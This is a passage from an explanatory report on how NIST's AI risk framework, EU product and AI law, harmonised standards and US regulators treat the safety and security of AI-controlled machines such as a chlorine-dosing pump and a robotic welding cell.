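A utility may choose only some of the actions under these headings and take them in almost any order, since NIST does not intend them as a checklist. However, NIST expects most users to start with mapping once they have set up their governance.

### What "safe" and "secure and resilient" mean

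The framework lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as two of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others concern validity and reliability, accountability, explanation, privacy and fairness.

NIST took its definition of "safe" from ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary meant mainly for information technology. A safe system does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The wording is older than the vocabulary, whose compilers report that they took such terms from existing ISO and IEC vocabularies and, where they found several definitions, chose those that best fitted the subject.

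NIST describes a "secure" system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three goals in ISO/IEC 27000, through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It gives no source for this definition. NIST adapted its definition of "resilient" from TS 5723. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events and changes, or keep working through them and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary".

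NIST's definition of "safe", like the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, describes an outcome, whatever its cause. If an intruder falsifies the chlorine readings and people fall ill, the system was neither safe nor secure. The table compares this approach with a division by cause, using four ways the pump could give a wrong dose.

| Cause of the wrong dose | Division by cause, as for cars | NIST's characteristics |
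|---|---|---|
| Chlorine sensor drifts | Safety: fault | Safe; valid and reliable |
| Storm makes the river cloudier than anything in the training data | Safety: functional insufficiency | Safe; valid and reliable |
| Operator leaves the AI in control while cleaning the sensor | Safety: foreseeable misuse | Safe; secure and resilient |
| Intruder falsifies the readings | Security | Safe; secure and resilient |

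"Safe" appears in every row, so the utility's safety engineers cannot treat the intruder as another team's responsibility. But the two headings do not show who should lead. NIST asks organisations to document roles and lines of communication, so the utility has to decide that itself.

The phrase "under defined conditions" could weaken the definition, because NIST does not specify who defines the conditions or whether they must include an attack. A supplier could define them as normal operation with untampered sensor readings and call the pump controller safe, even though anyone on the plant's network could change the dose. A buyer should therefore ask for the conditions in writing.

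NIST's later work on incidents also puts attacks and accidents together. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants, covering attacks on AI systems along with harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that a White House order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use this term instead of "AI", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.) Combining the two makes sense for incidents because the people who respond first often do not know the cause, as at Maroochy and the Saudi petrochemical plant.

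### Security, resilience and robustness

NIST distinguishes three terms that people often use loosely. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. For example, a robust pump controller still sets the right dose when a storm muddies the river. NIST discusses robustness under "valid and reliable", the characteristic on which it bases all the others.

*Resilience* is the ability to return to normal after an unexpected adverse event. If lightning knocks out the controller, a resilient system soon doses correctly again. *Security* includes resilience and adds measures to avoid, protect against and respond to attacks, such as a password on the controller or monitoring for forged readings.

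The boundaries are not entirely clear. If security includes resilience, then recovering from a lightning strike is strictly a security matter, which most security engineers would not expect. It is easier to treat security and resilience as overlapping, since a clean backup of the controller's software helps after either a lightning strike or an intrusion.

NIST places adversarial use under resilience, which it extends to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse) of the model or data". The category therefore covers both the careless operator and the intruder, whereas ISO 21448 covers only the operator. This grouping works well for designing the controller, because a limit on the dose helps in both cases. It is less helpful for prevention, because the operator needs training and a clearer control panel, neither of which would stop the intruder.

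NIST also lists three common security concerns that are specific to AI or take a particular form in AI systems. *Adversarial examples* are inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, such as readings that look normal to staff but lead the model to cut the dose. *Data poisoning* means corrupting the data a model learns from. The third concern is the theft of models or training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft from November 2026, classifies such attacks in more detail, by the type of learning method, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

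These distinctions matter for the pump because the intruder might never touch the controller. The intruder could instead alter the stored river readings and wait for the utility to retrain its model on them. A test of the controller's passwords and firewalls would miss this.

### Testing the pump for safety

The main instructions for testing these two characteristics are in MEASURE 2.6 and MEASURE 2.7. MEASURE 2.6, which covers safety, is much more demanding. Under it, the organisation evaluates the system regularly for safety risks. Before deployment, it must show that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance, and that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". The safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the time taken to respond to failures.

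The utility first has to choose its tolerance, because NIST does not supply one. Suppose it decides that a dangerous dose may reach customers at most once in ten years. By the same rule that applies to test-driving cars, it would need about 30 years of operation without one to show with 95% confidence that the system meets that limit. A single utility cannot gather that evidence in one year, as thirty similar plants could, so it would do better to limit what the AI system can do to the water.

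The pump's size is one limit on the dose. If the pump can deliver at most 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour, the dose at full flow cannot exceed 4 milligrams per litre, twice the target. But if demand falls to 100 cubic metres an hour at night, the same pump at full speed would give 20 milligrams per litre. So the utility also needs a simple device, separate from the AI system, that lowers the pump's maximum speed as the flow falls.

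Failing safely is also harder here than for a robot arm. Stopping an arm usually protects the people near it, but stopping the chlorine pump sends undisinfected water to the town unless the water is stopped too. The utility could have a basic controller take over and dose in proportion to the flow, or it could shut the plant and supply the town from a tank of treated water. At full demand, a 2,000 cubic metre tank would give staff four hours to fix the problem, provided the alarm sounded promptly.

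The phrase "made to operate beyond its knowledge limits" fits the storm, when the water is cloudier than any in the training data. It could also cover an attacker who feeds the model unfamiliar readings. In both cases, the utility could have the basic controller take over whenever readings leave the range the utility has tested. But an attacker who knows that range could stay inside it, which is one reason the pump also needs a security assessment.

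### Testing the pump for security

The single sentence of MEASURE 2.7 provides only that the system's security and resilience "are evaluated and documented" for the matters that the organisation identified while mapping. The utility would check who can change the target dose, whether someone could forge sensor readings, how the supplier delivers updates and how quickly staff could restore a clean copy of the software.

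A utility could satisfy the literal wording of MEASURE 2.7 by recording that the controller still has its factory password. MEASURE 2.6 gives it a stronger reason to change the password. NIST defines safety by outcomes, so the utility cannot easily show that a pump is safe when a stranger can set the dose.

Both entries refer back to the risks identified in the map function. If the people who did the mapping never considered an intruder, the safety and security tests could both omit that risk. From the start, the utility should include someone who understands control networks, and probably someone who has run the plant through a bad storm.

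The risk is also hard to estimate. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) uses probability for every kind of risk, and the map function lists past use and public incident reports among the evidence for that probability. Such records are useful for storms and sensor drift but, as with robots, a poor guide to what an intruder will do.

The pump controller belongs near the top of the utility's list of priorities, because NIST gives the most urgent priority to risks of serious injury or death. A hurried reader could rank it too low, because NIST also suggests that AI systems may deserve lower initial priority if they interact only with other computer systems and learn from non-sensitive data, such as data from the physical environment. The controller comes close to that description, since it never deals with a customer and holds no personal data, but NIST adds that such systems can still affect safety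 downstream.

### Where the detailed instructions are

For safety, NIST recommends learning from transport and healthcare and following existing standards for the sector or application. For example, a robot integrator would use ISO 10218, and a car maker would use ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For security, NIST refers readers to two of its own documents, the Cybersecurity Framework and the similarly titled Risk Management Framework, an older publication about information systems. A plant might also use IEC 62443 for its industrial controls.

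The security side is also getting AI-specific guidance sooner. In December 2025 NIST issued a preliminary draft of a Cybersecurity Framework Profile for AI (IR 8596). A *profile* adapts a general framework to a particular subject. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft goes through the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes, marks each as a high, moderate or foundational priority, and suggests sources on how to achieve it. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The pump controller falls mainly under the first, but the third matters even to a water utility that uses no AI.

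KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) reports that NIST intends organisations to use the profile together with the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI framework. The profile is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could treat it as a benchmark for cybersecurity. Comments closed on 30 January 2026. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft next, but apparently had not done so by early December.

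Also in December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia and several other countries published joint principles for using AI securely in *operational technology*, meaning computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. These principles apply more directly to the chlorine pump than either of NIST's general frameworks. Under them, operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether the plant needs it, set up governance for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. Before adopting AI, a utility that followed them would ask whether a basic controller that doses in proportion to flow would be good enough.

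NIST has started work on its own guidance for such plants. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of 7 April, proposed a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists water, energy and transport among the sectors the profile should serve.

The concept note brings safety and security closer together than the framework does. One of its examples is a plant-monitoring system that resists adversarial input and also detects when conditions move outside those in which engineers have verified it. The first feature would help against forged readings and the second against the storm. Sheh and Stanley also list robots and vehicles with redundant safety systems and predictable fail-safe controllers. They want to reconcile the definitions that AI specialists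 and infrastructure engineers use, which would be valuable because "robustness" already has two meanings. The framework uses it for performance in varied circumstances, and the concept note also refers to "adversarial robustness", which concerns attacks.

The two-page note invites operators to contribute examples and problems. NIST seems not to have released a draft of the profile by early December 2026. A utility installing an AI-controlled pump has the principles from CISA and its partners, but no finished NIST profile for its sector.

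### No thresholds, certificates or rule for trade-offs

NIST's framework does not set a maximum failure rate for the pump, as a performance level would for a robot's emergency stop. *Framing Risk* states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". There is also no official certificate showing that an AI system meets the framework. A buyer learns little from a supplier's claim that its pump controller is "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" unless the supplier explains which actions it took and what it found.

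NIST also provides no rule for choosing between characteristics when they conflict. It says that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but that the choice depends on the values at stake and should be transparent and justifiable. For example, if a stronger login delays an operator who needs to stop an overdose, the utility has to decide how much delay to accept.

Defenders of the framework usually reply that a general framework should leave these matters to each sector. No single failure rate would suit a chatbot, a car and a chlorine pump, and drinking water regulators know far more about safe doses than NIST's AI specialists. NIST tells organisations to follow their sector's existing limits and to define a reasonable tolerance only where there are none. This is a good reason to leave out numbers, as ISO/PAS 8800 also does for cars.

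The reply is weaker where a sector has rules for its product but not for the AI that makes it. Limits on chlorine in drinking water set the acceptable dose, but not how often a utility's model may miss that dose or how much testing is enough. NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to apply in some settings where people cannot settle on a risk tolerance. It also notes that small and medium-sized organisations may face different difficulties from large ones. A small-town utility, for example, may have one engineer and nobody who can assess a learned model.

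Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that time is short. They compare the spread of AI in critical infrastructure to utilities connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which brought security problems the utilities still struggle with. They find few guardrails for the most serious risks and want protective measures in place before changing course becomes too expensive. Their comparison supports writing detailed guidance for each sector soon, but it does not require NIST to put sector limits into its general framework.

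The framework's effect is also hard to judge. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) left evaluating its effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check whether it had improved how they manage risk. Test results from the plant are therefore stronger evidence that a pump is safe than use of the framework is.

NIST is revising the framework but appeared not to have published a new version by early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes would not affect the definitions of "safe" and "secure and resilient", although NIST could change these too. NIST will update the companion Playbook, which suggests ways to carry out each action, only after it revises the framework.

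## How does European Union law join the two?

European Union (EU) law makes one company, the manufacturer, responsible for preventing injuries from both accidents and attacks, and unlike NIST's framework it is binding. Four laws matter most for a machine that AI helps to control:

- The *Machinery Regulation* sets safety requirements for machines, including protection against attacks that could injure someone.
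- The *AI Act* sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under a change made in July 2026, these will reach machinery through the Machinery Regulation.
- The *Cyber Resilience Act* sets security requirements for products that connect to other devices or networks.
- The *Product Liability Directive* lets injured people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product.

Suppose an integrator in Germany builds the welding cell, with its AI vision model, and sells it to a factory in Spain in March 2027. The integrator counts as the manufacturer because it turns the robot, sensors and software into a working machine and sells that machine under its own name. A factory that builds a cell for its own use also counts as the manufacturer. The Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act largely exclude cars, which have their own approval rules, but the liability directive covers them.

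### One annex for faults, design limits, misuse and attacks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The health and safety requirements in its Annex III cover all four explanations for the broken wrist. If part of the distance sensor fails, the arm must stop. Guards must be hard to bypass, and the maker must plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching over the barrier. Errors in the control system's logic must not create a hazardous situation, which probably covers the vision model that misses a crouching worker.

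Section 1.2.1 covers intruders by requiring control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The 2006 directive referred only to external influences and did not mention attackers.

Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, adds more specific duties:

- Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
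- The maker must identify the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption.
- The machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely.
- The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

These duties apply to the falsified stopping time in the welding cell. The stopping time is safety-critical data, so the maker has to protect it, and the cell has to record the change. The record would not stop the arm from hitting someone that afternoon, but investigators could use a good record to see when the value changed and which account changed it. They might still have to find out who was using the account.

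How much protection a maker must provide depends on what "reasonably foreseeable" means for an attacker. An attacker's behaviour is harder to predict than ordinary misuse because it depends more on skill and motive. A maker can plainly foresee that someone will try the factory password and, since Triton, that someone will attack a safety controller. It is much less clear whether a maker should foresee an unpublished method of attack. The duty also applies only "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", so a large networked press needs more protection than a small machine with no connections.

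The term "third parties" in section 1.2.1 may not cover a shift leader who borrows a colleague's password to raise a speed limit. Another part of the section covers this case by requiring the control system to prevent operators from making changes that could lead to a hazardous situation. The same rule applies to changes the machine makes to its own settings while it is learning.

### When an independent assessor must check the AI

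The makers of most machines assess their own products. For a few categories, the European Union requires an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent assessor that a government has designated. Two of these categories cover safety components and built-in safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The notified body examines these systems against the requirements of Annex III, so the same review should cover both the failure to detect a worker and the falsification of a setting.

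The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The phrase could cover any model whose behaviour came from training, or only a model that continues to change after the sale. Annex III supports the narrower meaning, since it tells makers to assess hazards that could arise later from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour. Under that meaning, the vision model's route depends on how it reaches the factory:

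| How the model reaches the factory | Continues to learn in use | Fixed after training |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells it as a separate device for detecting people | Notified body | Notified body, unless the supplier follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement |
| The integrator builds it into the cell | Notified body, for the AI system only | Integrator's own assessment |

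A fixed model can miss a crouching worker just as easily as one that continues to learn, though there is some reason to treat it more lightly because it will not change after the maker has tested it. Oddly, the same fixed model may need an independent assessment when a supplier sells it separately but not when an integrator builds it in. The Commission could reduce the confusion by publishing a clear definition.

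The regulation sets extra requirements for self-evolving systems. Such systems must not move the machine outside its defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also record data on its safety decisions, which the maker keeps for a year. These records exist "exclusively" to show an authority that the machine complies. An injured worker may therefore struggle to obtain them, although the liability directive gives courts a general power to order disclosure of evidence.

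### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI Act of 2024 originally applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, in addition to the Machinery Regulation. Article 9 requires a continuous process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. Robustness concerns errors and faults in the system and its surroundings, while cybersecurity concerns unauthorised attempts to alter the system's behaviour, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. In the welding cell, Article 15 would be relevant both to a crouching worker and to one whose jacket had a printed pattern that hid people from the camera.

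These articles no longer apply directly to machinery. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act (official text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For products under Section B, the AI Act still determines which AI systems are high-risk, but most of its duties do not apply.

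The Commission must instead use *delegated acts* to add equivalent health and safety requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These are detailed rules that take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects. The new requirements must reflect Articles 9 and 15 and several others, including those on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

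The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems:

| High-risk AI system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the AI Act lists itself, such as safety components in water supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

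The delay does not affect the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, so the welding cell must meet those in March 2027. It is less clear which requirements will apply if the integrator sells the same model after August 2028. For systems directly under the AI Act, the omnibus lets a maker keep selling new units of an unchanged design without meeting the new requirements, provided the first unit went on sale before they applied. The delegated acts will have to settle whether machinery gets similar treatment. If it does, makers will have a strong incentive to launch new models just before the deadline.

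The scope of the future requirements also depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is uncertain. An AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. A fixed vision model that the integrator built into the cell might therefore need no assessment by a notified body and fall outside the new AI requirements.

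The omnibus also tries to clarify what counts as a safety component. A program that only optimises performance does not count unless its failure or malfunction would endanger someone. For example, a second AI program in the cell might plan the arm's path to save time. It probably does not count if a separate device keeps the arm slow near people whatever path the program chooses. The definition does not mention attacks, so it is less clear how to treat a program that is harmless when it breaks down but dangerous when an intruder controls it.

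For infrastructure, a recital (an explanatory passage) in the original AI Act separates safety from security more sharply by not counting components meant solely for cybersecurity as safety components. In the water plant, an AI system that prevents chlorine overdoses could therefore be high-risk, while one that only monitors the network for intruders would not be, even though its failure could let someone change the dose.

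KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the machinery amendment appeared at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. The title of the original proposal mentioned only the AI Act and the EU's aviation safety law. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that members approved the omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

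### Attacks that need not injure anyone

Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 concern attacks that could make a machine unsafe. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers attacks that endanger no one, such as the theft of the welding programs. It applies to products expected to connect to a device or network, so it would cover the cell, the robot and any vision software that a supplier sells separately.

Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker will have to assess the product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, use secure default settings and provide security updates. The update period is normally at least five years and has to reflect how long people are likely to use the product, so a welding robot will probably need longer. The cell sold in March 2027 will not have to meet these requirements unless someone substantially modifies it after they take effect.

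The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products sold before December 2027. Manufacturers that learn that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

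This should give authorities a better record of attacks on machines, which they have lacked. But makers do not have to report a weakness that only well-meaning researchers have exploited, and authorities will not necessarily publish what they receive. Reporting also depends on someone recognising the attack, and a 24-hour deadline would not have helped anyone notice the intruder at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

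The Cyber Resilience Act also makes it easier to comply with Article 15 of the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, to the extent that the maker's declaration of conformity covers that part. The maker must still show accuracy and robustness separately, which is sensible because good passwords and prompt updates do not help a camera recognise a crouching worker.

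The omnibus repeats this rule in a new paragraph of Article 42. But Article 42 is not among the provisions that still apply to machinery, so the Commission may need to put a similar rule in the delegated acts. Otherwise an integrator could have to demonstrate the same protection under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation. According to a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act, complying with that Act should make it easier to satisfy sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but the manufacturer must demonstrate this.

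### Who pays when an attack injures someone

The Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national governments to write it into their own laws. It covers software as well as physical products. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but generally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage.

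A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider the relevant safety requirements, including "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The worker with the broken wrist could therefore argue that the cell was defective because its sensor was unreliable, its vision model missed crouching people or anyone could use the factory password to change its speed limit.

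An attacker's involvement does not by itself reduce the maker's liability. If a court sets the damages at €200,000, the maker of a defective cell owes the whole amount even if the attacker was mostly to blame. The maker can try to recover money from the attacker, but will often be unable to find them. This is fair to the worker, who had even less chance than the maker of preventing the attack. However, a court may reduce the damages if the worker was also at fault, for example by reaching over the barrier.

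The maker is not liable for every attack. If an exceptionally skilled group broke into a strongly protected cell, a court could decide that people were not entitled to expect a machine to withstand such an attack. The factory password and the skilled group are easy cases, and courts will have to decide the harder ones in between.

Under the directive, if the worker shows that the cell broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, the court also presumes that the cell was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. A maker that ignored section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation could therefore face both action from an authority and a stronger claim from the worker. Makers may also be liable for a weakness that appears after the sale if they could have supplied the necessary security update and did not.

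The directive does not compensate the factory for lost production or stolen welding programs. Those losses depend on contracts, insurance and other national laws.

### Duties and start dates

| Law and duty | Danger covered | Responsible party | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Attacks, whether or not they could injure anyone | Manufacturer | 11 September 2026 |
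| Product Liability Directive: compensate injured people | Defects, including weaknesses that an attacker exploits | Manufacturer and makers of defective components; sometimes importers and others | 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9: protect safety software and data, and record interventions | Accidental and malicious corruption that could create a hazard | Manufacturer, including an integrator | 20 January 2027 |
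| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1: build control systems that prevent hazardous situations | Faults, logic errors, human error and foreseeable attacks | Manufacturer, including an integrator | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex I: obtain a third-party assessment | Failures of self-evolving safety systems | Manufacturer, with a notified body | 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: secure design and updates | Attacks, whether or not they could injure anyone | Manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
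| AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Design limits, misuse and attacks on high-risk AI | Probably the manufacturer; the delegated acts will set the details | By 2 August 2028 |

A company that changes a machine after the sale, even digitally, can also take on the manufacturer's duties. Under the Machinery Regulation, this happens if the original maker did not plan the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protection. If the Spanish factory installed a different vision model and then had to add a safety device and alter the safety controls to make the cell safe, it would probably become responsible for showing that the modified cell complied.

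### The dispute over duplicated assessment

Machine builders objected to applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to the same AI system. Both laws require a risk assessment, technical documents and a check that the product complies. For the vision model, an integrator might have had to show twice that it had considered foreseeable misuse and protected the system from intruders. This would have been especially hard for small firms, where the same few engineers often do both the design and the paperwork.

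EU lawmakers accepted part of this complaint, acknowledging in a recital in the omnibus that applying both laws to machinery "might lead to overlaps". EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer will in principle no longer need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

The case for keeping both laws is that they deal with different risks. Another recital lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency, and describes the AI Act as complementing product laws without duplicating them. The two recitals can be reconciled, because two laws can require different evidence and still make a company repeat similar procedures. The AI Act's detailed rules on training data, for example, have no real equivalent in the current Annex III.

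Moving everything into the Machinery Regulation could also weaken the protection of fundamental rights. The AI Act protects these rights as well as health and safety, but the omnibus requires the Commission to add "health and safety requirements" for machinery. If the vision model detected people with darker skin less reliably, that would still be a safety problem. But the new requirements might not cover managers using the cell's camera to watch individual workers, although data protection law would.

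One assessor can check a machine against requirements from both laws, so removing the second assessment is reasonable, but removing the requirements would be much harder to justify. The omnibus calls for protection "consistent" with the AI Act. This wording gives the Commission some freedom in writing the delegated acts, so the effect on safety depends on how fully those acts carry over Articles 9 and 15.

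Machinery still falls under separate laws on safety and cybersecurity. The European Union reduces the paperwork slightly by allowing a single declaration of conformity to cover all the laws that require one. The omnibus also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product laws together. These standards would reduce duplication without weakening the requirements, but they will take time to write.

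### Which harmonised standards are ready

A harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance only under the law for which the European Commission has cited it. On 7 September 2026, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) cited both parts of EN ISO 10218, the European version of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, but under the old machinery directive. The same decision repeals the whole list of citations from 20 January 2027, so this citation will have lasted about four and a half months.

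CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European version of the new edition of Part 1, includes an annex that relates it to the requirements of the 2006 directive. The Commission would have to cite the standard again under the Machinery Regulation to restore the presumption. Until then, the integrator can use the standard as good evidence of sound engineering, but has to show separately how the cell meets the new requirements.

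A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to cover protection against corruption. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists both accidental and malicious corruption in the standard's scope. The European Commission had requested a standard on this subject by 20 January 2026, a year before the regulation applies. *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, by IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software and training, reported in October 2026 that the final draft was still being voted on. The Commission must also cite the finished standard before the standard creates a presumption of conformity.

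Under the draft, the integrator would first list the parts of the control system that matter for safety, such as the stored stopping time, the sensor signals and the remote-maintenance connection. It would estimate how exposed each part is, what an attacker could do and how long an attack would take. It would then give each safety function a *safety-related security level* from 0 to 3. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, and level 3 is for functions that face a significant or critical potential for attack.

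Manufacturers that already use IEC 62443 could follow it instead. IBF Solutions notes that EN 50742 is meant to keep existing safety functions effective, so it will not cover every duty under the Cyber Resilience Act.

The result depends on what the integrator assumes about the factory, because level 0 may be too weak if someone later connects the cell to a network. The draft gives makers examples of how to document such assumptions. It also requires readable records of interventions or, where digital records are impractical, physical evidence such as a broken seal.

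Standards for the AI Act are also late, which is one reason the omnibus postponed the Act's duties. Once those standards are ready, machine makers will be able to use them for the new AI requirements until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation. Walking robots are a separate difficulty. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that none of five relevant ISO documents had appeared.

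The legal duties apply whether or not the standards are ready. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to limit their liability by considering the latest scientific and technical knowledge. For the cell sold in March 2027, the integrator could use EN ISO 10218 for the robot and IEC 62443 for the controls, and compare its work with the draft of EN 50742. It should also record why it considered some attacks foreseeable and others not, since an authority or a court may later ask.

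## Who is responsible in the United States, Britain and China?

American law divides responsibility mainly by where people use a machine. Warehouse robots, cars, robot lawn mowers and surgical robots come under four federal authorities, and only the medical device regulator reviews cybersecurity before sale. Britain and China place more of the duties on manufacturers, as the European Union does. The United States has also begun to bar some machines because of where they come from, a policy with a different aim from preventing accidents or ordinary attacks.

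Suppose a mobile robot has a flaw, like the ones Makris and Finisterre found in Unitree's robots, that lets a stranger within wireless range take control and drive it into people. If the robot has not yet hurt anyone, who has to act?

### Four American authorities

If the robot works in a warehouse, the employer is responsible. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on a 1970 law that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA would have to show that the employer or its industry recognised the danger, which is easier once someone has published a warning. The maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025. OSHA has to ask a federal court to stop work that puts people in imminent danger.

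The employer can switch the robot off or disconnect it, but usually cannot fix its software. OSHA cannot order the manufacturer to fix it, because OSHA's powers cover only employers. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, can publish an advisory about the flaw, but private companies do not have to follow the advisory.

In the United States, responsibility for a car falls on its manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles and needs no approval before sale. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days and offer a free remedy, and NHTSA can order a recall if it refuses. A security flaw can count as a defect, as in the Jeep recall. NHTSA said in a 2016 bulletin that it would weigh how long ago the flaw was discovered and factors similar to those in ISO/SAE 21434's feasibility scores, such as the expertise an attack requires. NHTSA's 2022 advice on preventing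 such flaws is voluntary, so the agency's powers matter mostly after a flawed car is on the road.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers home products such as robot mowers. A maker, importer or seller must notify the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that creates a substantial hazard. The CPSC can order a repair, replacement or refund after a hearing. In 2018 it expressed interest in products that become dangerous when someone changes their software, maliciously or carelessly, but said it would not deal with the security of personal data. Its role therefore covers cases where a stranger starts a mower's blades, but not cases where the stranger only watches the garden through the mower's camera.

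The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, reviews both the cybersecurity of medical devices and their safety for patients. Since 2023, a company that applies to sell a device with software and an internet connection has had to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, a process for issuing updates and a list of the software components. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks them. The maker of a surgical robot, for example, must address the risk of intrusion as well as patient safety.

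The FDA also acts on flaws in devices already in use. In 2017 it approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because a nearby attacker could have changed their pacing or drained their batteries. It knew of no patients harmed by such an attack. The FDA's approach is a reasonable model for machines that can easily kill someone, though reviewing every robot vacuum this thoroughly would be slow and expensive.

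### National security as a separate aim

*National security* is the protection of a country against hostile states and comparable dangers. A robot vacuum that never injures anyone could still threaten national security if a foreign government used its camera to spy. Dependence on foreign robots could also threaten it if another government could cut off the supply.

National security differs from ordinary cybersecurity mainly in whether defenders trust the manufacturer. Security engineers normally do. The manufacturer signs its updates with a secret key, and the robot installs any update with a valid signature. If a government compels the manufacturer to send a harmful update, the robot will install it because the signature is still valid. The best argument for restricting machines by origin is that no test on the day of sale can rule out such an update, because the harmful software may not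 exist yet.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on cars, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the US Commerce Department determined that China and Russia can compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their intelligence services. Those governments could then use access through a car's parts to extract data or manipulate the car remotely. The rule also cites malicious software that China has already placed in American infrastructure networks.

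The rule covers connectivity systems, which let a car communicate by mobile network, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and the software of automated driving systems. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives these start dates:

| What the rule bars | Start |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling cars with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
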